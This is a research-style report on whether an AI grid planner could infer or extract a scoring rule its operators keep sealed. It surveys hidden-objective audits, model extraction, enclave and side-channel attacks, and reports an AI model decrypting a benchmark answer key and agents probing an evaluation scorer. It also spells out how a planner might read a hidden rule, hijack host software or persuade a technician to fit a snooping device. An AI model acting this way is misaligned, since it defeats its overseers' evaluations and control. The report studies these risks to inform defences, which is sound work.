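GPT-4o did best with about ten random examples and did not improve when given more, up to 100. A Bayesian inference program, which weighs the possible rules against all the evidence, kept improving, so the examples contained more information than GPT-4o extracted from them.

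GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own queries. Geng and colleagues gave it ten random examples and then let it make up to 50 queries, and it kept improving on all three kinds of rule. In one language, every string has some number of As, the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o's first description allowed the numbers of As and Bs to differ. It then tried strings with unequal numbers, found that the language did not allow them, and corrected its description.

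When a second copy of GPT-4o read the first copy's queries and answers, it described the rules less well than the copy that had asked. A different model, Llama 3.3, gained little or nothing from GPT-4o's log, though it improved when it asked its own questions. Better data therefore does not fully explain the benefit of choosing queries. If planners had the same weakness, pooling answers between copies would help them less than one would expect from the number of answers. The operators should not rely on this weakness, because a planner could hand the log to an ordinary statistics program.

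The best strategy, in which GPT-4o analysed its data before asking more questions, scored only 50.8 out of 100 for programs and 34.7 for languages. Another version of GPT-4o scored each description by comparing it with the true rule, so the scores measure how well the strategy recovered something like the text of the rule, not how well it predicted the rule's answers.

The researchers also examined 20 failures for each kind of rule. In 17 of the program failures, GPT-4o had invented a rule that was too complicated. In 16 of the equation failures, it had overlooked evidence it already had. More capable models probably make both mistakes less often, as the progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests, so GPT-4o's scores are a poor guide to what a current planner would miss. The black boxes' answers also contained no noise, which made the task easier than it might be in practice.

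### Audits of models with a concealed objective

In an alignment audit, it is the AI system that contains the hidden objective, and people or other AI systems try to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things they reward by mistake. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

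This is the most direct comparison of inside access with query access, but only one team worked without inside access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more, or whether other people would have succeeded with queries alone. Knowing which mattered more is important for a sealed component, because a planner that holds a reward model as code has the weights but would not normally have the examples the designers trained it on.

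Later work has automated the auditor and used many more models. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a particular country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its hidden behaviour. An AI agent investigates each model with a set of tools that the researchers can vary.

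The most effective tools in AuditBench used other models to generate many different prompts for the model under investigation. This requires only query access, so the result weakens the impression from the four-team study that an auditor needs to see inside the model. However, the two studies used different models and objectives, and an agent can send far more varied prompts than a team of people can in a few days.

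The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Models trained on synthetic documents (texts written to teach the behaviour) were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. Better training against confessing made the audits harder still. Designers therefore have some control over how easily an auditor can discover the behaviour they train into a model.

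It is unclear how much of this would carry over to the grid. Training against confession would achieve nothing for a component that returns only a number. The planner would have to rely on varied inputs, which worked best in AuditBench. Its task is easier than the auditors' because it knows that the component scores schedules, and the component applies the scoring rule to every draft it submits. The auditors do not know what kind of behaviour they are looking for, and a secret loyalty might affect only a few conversations.

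### Copying a neural network through its answers

Researchers extract a network by recovering its weights or by making a copy that gives almost exactly the same answers. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied neural networks closely enough to match nearly all their answers. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem as an attack on a cipher and recovered the weights almost perfectly. Their attack applies to ReLU networks, whose outputs change linearly with the input except at points where a unit switches on or off. Queries near those points reveal information about the weights.

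"Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models" describes an attack that copied a network with 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in less than an hour. The attack used about 3 million queries ($2^{21.5}$), or 30 per parameter. On every possible input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most $2^{-25}$, about 3 parts in 100 million. Copying a network with 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries, and that copy was even more precise.

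Recovering a weighted sum takes about one query per weight, so the complexity of a neural network provides some protection. At 30 queries per parameter, a reward model with 7 billion parameters would take 210 billion queries, or nearly seven years at a thousand per second. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the method works on such a model or that the number of queries would grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

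Researchers have extracted only parts of large commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20 in queries. This layer turns the model's internal state into scores for each possible next fragment of text. The recovered version may differ from the original, but only in ways that don't affect the model's answers. They also confirmed that ada and babbage represent each fragment with 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they found the corresponding number and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

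The last layer does only a small part of a model's computation, and the planner could not learn from it how a reward model scores a blackout. But *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists other parts that researchers had already extracted, including prompts. If the operators wrote their objective as a prompt for a language model that scores schedules, a prompt-extraction attack could expose the text.

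More recent papers try to remove the assumptions behind the 2020 attack, including the assumption that the attacker sees exact numerical outputs. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) cites work by Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues on extracting deep networks in polynomial time from labels alone. It also cites a paper by Ito, Miura and Todo, who ask in their title whether such attacks are "really polynomial". A designer might try to protect a network by hiding its scores and returning only "accepted" or "rejected". This could work for a deep network if the number of queries needed to extract it grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the protection is much weaker if the number grows only polynomially.

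Another assumption was that the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect. Two papers from September 2026 drop this assumption. One is the paper that cites both sides of the dispute about labels, and the other is *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), which deals with convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Designers therefore have less reason to rely on a secret architecture for protection, which is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle.

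### Why the number of queries varies so much

A person can work out the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 level in a few dozen actions at most, while extracting a small network took 3 million queries. Part of the difference is the precision required, since a player only needs to recognise a win, whereas Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov wanted to recover every weight. The player also starts with much more knowledge, expecting objects to stay in one piece and goals to be of a familiar kind, so a handful of observations can rule out nearly every alternative. An attacker has no comparable expectations about a hundred thousand weights.

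The grid's scoring rule is more like the game, because the planner can guess much of it and needs queries mainly to find the exact numbers. Replacing a readable rule with a large neural network would make the exact weights much harder to recover, but the planner could still guess much of what the network rewards.

Access to a system's internals or training data should matter most when ordinary behaviour rarely reveals the secret. A language model with a hidden loyalty may answer thousands of questions normally, so an auditor who can search its training data has an advantage. A trip wire in the scoring rule is similar, since almost no draft triggers it. The rest of the scoring rule affects every answer, so such access should matter less for recovering it. The extraction experiments didn't need this access because what they recovered also affected every answer.

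No one in these experiments designed an objective to be both useful and hard to infer. ARC Prize rejected games whose goals too few people could find. Geng and colleagues took their rules from studies of how people learn, and the extraction researchers attacked networks that their makers had trained to be accurate or to be sold. The models in AuditBench come closest, because their makers trained them to keep a secret, but that training taught them not to confess it, rather than to make it hard to infer. The schemes in CryptanalysisBench were designed to resist attack, and most survived, but none of them could guide a planner towards a better schedule.

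A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. One group would design a scoring rule, plant several loopholes in it, and decide how much detail its answers give. A capable AI system would get 10,000 queries to the sealed rule. The designers would succeed only if the system used the scores to produce better schedules but could not predict scores for new drafts or find the loopholes. Another copy of the system would get the readable rule, so the experimenters could measure how much the seal reduced the number of loopholes found.

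## What has happened to sealed graders, answer keys and secure hardware in use

People already use seals to keep test answers from the AI systems they test and to keep customers' data from the owner of the server that processes it. Most of the failures so far came from decisions such as where to store the key, who may download the file and which machine runs the program.

### An answer key that Claude decrypted

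BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Its public version includes encrypted answers. Anthropic used it to test Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In one version of the test, a lead agent delegated to other agents that could search the web and run code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, on two questions Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified it as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

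In one of these cases, Opus 4.6 had processed about 30 million tokens (fragments of text) in twelve languages, and hundreds of searches had failed. The question was so oddly specific that the model began to consider whether someone had written it for a test. It went through known benchmarks, ruling one out after checking 122 of its questions. It then found BrowseComp's public code, which contained the encryption method and the key. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and wrote a program that decrypted all 1,266 answers. It checked one of its two answers with an ordinary search and submitted the other directly.

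Opus 4.6 tried the same strategy on 16 more questions and failed because of obstacles such as unreadable file formats and pages that required a login. The encryption apparently did not stop any of the 18 attempts.

The two decryptions amount to 0.16% of the questions. The Decoder gives higher rates, 0.87% for the team of agents and 0.24% for a single agent, but these match a broader count in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). That count lists 11 "unintended solutions" by the team and 3 by the single agent, and seems to include answers that had leaked onto the web in other ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the team's 11 questions, the team still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. A team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents also had 11 unintended solutions, and Anthropic reports that it got only 5 of those questions right in a rerun.

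In March, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 scores it had published a month earlier, after an improved check for cheating. A seal can therefore fail without its owners noticing at first.

### Encryption with a published key

BrowseComp's encryption flips bits of the text according to a key. By Kerckhoffs's principle, its security depends on keeping that key secret. The key was public, so anyone who looked for it could decrypt the text.

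Researchers had recommended this kind of arrangement for a different purpose, which was to keep test answers out of the training data that automatic crawlers collect from the web. In *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) advised people who publish test data to encrypt it and post the key alongside. They considered a password-protected zip file sufficient because they assumed that AI developers did not want to cheat, and they left protection against adversaries to other researchers. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to good practice for benchmarks, also describes encryption with a public key as a defence against "non-adversarial crawling".

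A person could always have done what Opus 4.6 did. Jacovi and colleagues relied on people not wanting to, and on crawlers not looking for the key. An AI system that searches the web, reads code and writes programs can find the key as a person would, and may do so simply because the question is hard.

A stricter arrangement is a leaderboard with hidden answers. Developers submit their model's answers to a server and get back only a result, so they have only query access to the answer key. Jacovi and colleagues found that few people run such servers, because they take time and money, and that hosts tend to shut them down eventually. Users avoid them too. In a sample of five datasets with leaderboards, the developers of an average of 4.2 models per dataset had used the openly available development questions instead of submitting results. Hiding the answers also doesn't stop anyone from reading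 the questions and working out their own answer key.

### The incentive to look for a scorer

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato note in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), however, that OpenAI's first disclosure said the breach had reached an answer key. They also warn against drawing conclusions about frequency or intent from a single event in which the testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings.

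Concealing a score can give an AI system a reason to look for it. Suppose the planner has two schedules, one with fewer blackouts and one with less overtime. One will score 80 and the other 60, but the planner doesn't know which. Choosing blindly would earn it 70 points on average, while reading the scoring rule first would earn it 80, so reading the rule is worth 10 points. If the operators published the rule, the planner would have nothing to gain from breaking in to read it, though it could then search the rule for loopholes.

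The incentive also disappears in this example if the planner can submit both drafts before it chooses, since it will get the 80 points anyway. The incentive is strongest when the planner gets a score only once, after the work is finished, as in most tests. Operators who limit queries to protect the rule therefore make it more valuable to the planner, so they need better security around the server.

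Finding out how a scorer works can help an AI system in two ways, which Angulo and colleagues separate because they need different defences. The system might obtain the correct answers, which designers can try to prevent by isolating the test and reviewing the logs. It might also change what the scorer does with an answer, and preventing that requires a better scorer. Angulo and colleagues do not count telling the system not to look for answers as a control, because that works only if the system obeys. Opus 4.6 had no such instruction for BrowseComp, which is partly why Anthropic did not treat its behaviour as a security problem.

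### Processors that keep secrets from their owner

If the planner has to keep working during a network outage, a secure processor would be a much faster alternative to obfuscation. The operators could install one at the planner's site and run the program in its protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The planner would send drafts to the enclave and receive scores, but could not read the program.

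Secure hardware is meant to provide privacy and integrity even against an attacker who can modify any of the machine's software (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that it is running the code the customer asked for (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The operators would check the attestation before sending the scoring program. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines (simulated computers that share one server).

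The memory chips are outside the processor, so the processor encrypts what it stores in them. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device that fits between the memory and the rest of the machine.

Researchers at KU Leuven and colleagues in Britain developed Battering RAM, an attack that works on machines with DDR4 memory, an older type. It needs a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The device behaves normally while the machine starts up and checks itself. Someone then flips a switch, and the device redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this lets the attacker corrupt encrypted data or replay old data.

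WireTap only observes encrypted memory traffic. It works because the memory encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always has the same encrypted form. According to Intel, the researchers used this to build a dictionary of encrypted values and their meanings. The method suits data with few possible values. If one address always held the planner's latest score, for example, a dictionary of 101 entries would cover every score from 0 to 100. The cipher of Barak and colleagues avoids this problem by using a new random string for every encryption, but the processor would need extra memory to store those strings.

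TEE.fail extends WireTap to DDR5, the newer type of memory. The equipment costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025), but the attacker also has to take control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. According to Schneier on Security, the whole procedure takes three minutes. In the grid case, the planner might be able to break into the operating system on its own, but it would need to persuade a technician to install the device.

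The attackers also extracted attestation keys, which may matter more than the data on any one machine. Someone who has such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for a secure one, as The Hacker News (2025) reports of WireTap. The operators would find the attestation valid and send their scoring program to a machine where the attacker could read it. According to SecurityWeek, keys stolen with TEE.fail also undermine the protection on Nvidia's graphics processors, which operators would probably need to run a large reward model.

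None of these attacks broke the cipher itself. According to SC Media, TEE.fail exploits the deterministic way the processors use AES.

### The makers' replies and the attacks of 2026

Intel and AMD responded that their products were never meant to resist physical attacks. AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail for this reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel maintains the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists newer processors as affected.

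This limit is reasonable for a customer who fears remote hackers, but less useful to one who fears the machine's owner, whose staff can open the case. A secure processor at the planner's site would be in the same situation. AMD has sometimes done more than its stated limits require. In December 2025, it released fixes for another physical attack outside those limits, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

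Some of the attacks published in 2026 need no physical access. *New 'StackWarp' Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* (Kovacs, January 2026) reports a software attack that lets an intruder run code inside protected virtual machines on five generations of AMD processors. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that misdirects messages between parts of the processor during startup, so that its security co-processor sets up the protection incorrectly. The attacker can then read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that this attack works every time and needs no code inside the victim's virtual machine.

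The makers can't dismiss these attacks as physical. They also matter more for an AI system, because a planner that had taken over the host's software could carry them out without a technician. However, software flaws are often easier to repair than hardware flaws. AMD issued fixes in August for two more flaws, Skyfall and Mior, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that server makers would not get the full firmware until November and December. A planner could use the flaws in the meantime. In September, the same outlet reported DDRop, a hardware attack that breaks the protection in both Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. It silently discards data on its way to memory, so old values remain in place of new ones.

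The number of published attacks does not show how often secure processors fail in practice, because researchers publish the attacks that work and don't write papers about servers that stayed secure. BrowseComp is unusual because the total number of questions is known, and Opus 4.6 left the answer key alone on nearly all of them. Even there, people can count only the cases they can observe. Angulo and colleagues point out that only tests of agents produce logs detailed enough for anyone to notice a model acquiring answers.

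### Timing, power and other side channels

An attacker can also learn a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes, how much power it draws and which parts of memory it uses. Cryptographers call these side channels.

Suppose the scoring program checks a 128-bit maintenance code, written as 32 digits with 16 possible values each, and replies only "wrong" to an incorrect guess. It compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with more correct digits at the start. The planner can try all 16 values for the first digit, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the next. It needs at most 512 different guesses instead of up to $2^{128}$, although it may have to repeat each one many times to average out random delays.

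Programmers can prevent this by writing constant-time code, which takes the same time to run whatever the secret is, but other side channels remain. According to The Hacker News, the deterministic encryption that WireTap exploits also lets an attacker break constant-time cryptographic code, because repeated values in memory remain recognisable.

The memory addresses a program uses can reveal a secret even when the memory's contents are unreadable. Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that someone with physical access to the machine can see which addresses a protected program uses, because the processor does not encrypt them. If the grid's program consulted its table of hospitals only for schedules that cut off a hospital, an observer could tell which draft schedules triggered that rule.

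An attacker can take power measurements without a probe. PowerHooK, an attack on AMD's protected virtual machines, uses software to make the processor repeat the same steps until the secret stands out from the noise in its power readings. It can recover parts of an AES key. AMD replied that the researchers had found another way to exploit known vulnerabilities, and that on SEV-SNP the method depends on access to the processor's power-reporting interface.

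Timing is the main side channel for a planner that has only query access, because the planner can measure how long each score takes to arrive. The operators can hide most differences in timing by returning every score a fixed time after the query. For instance, if a calculation takes between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, the server could always answer one second after it receives a draft. A thousand drafts sent one after another would then take about 17 minutes.
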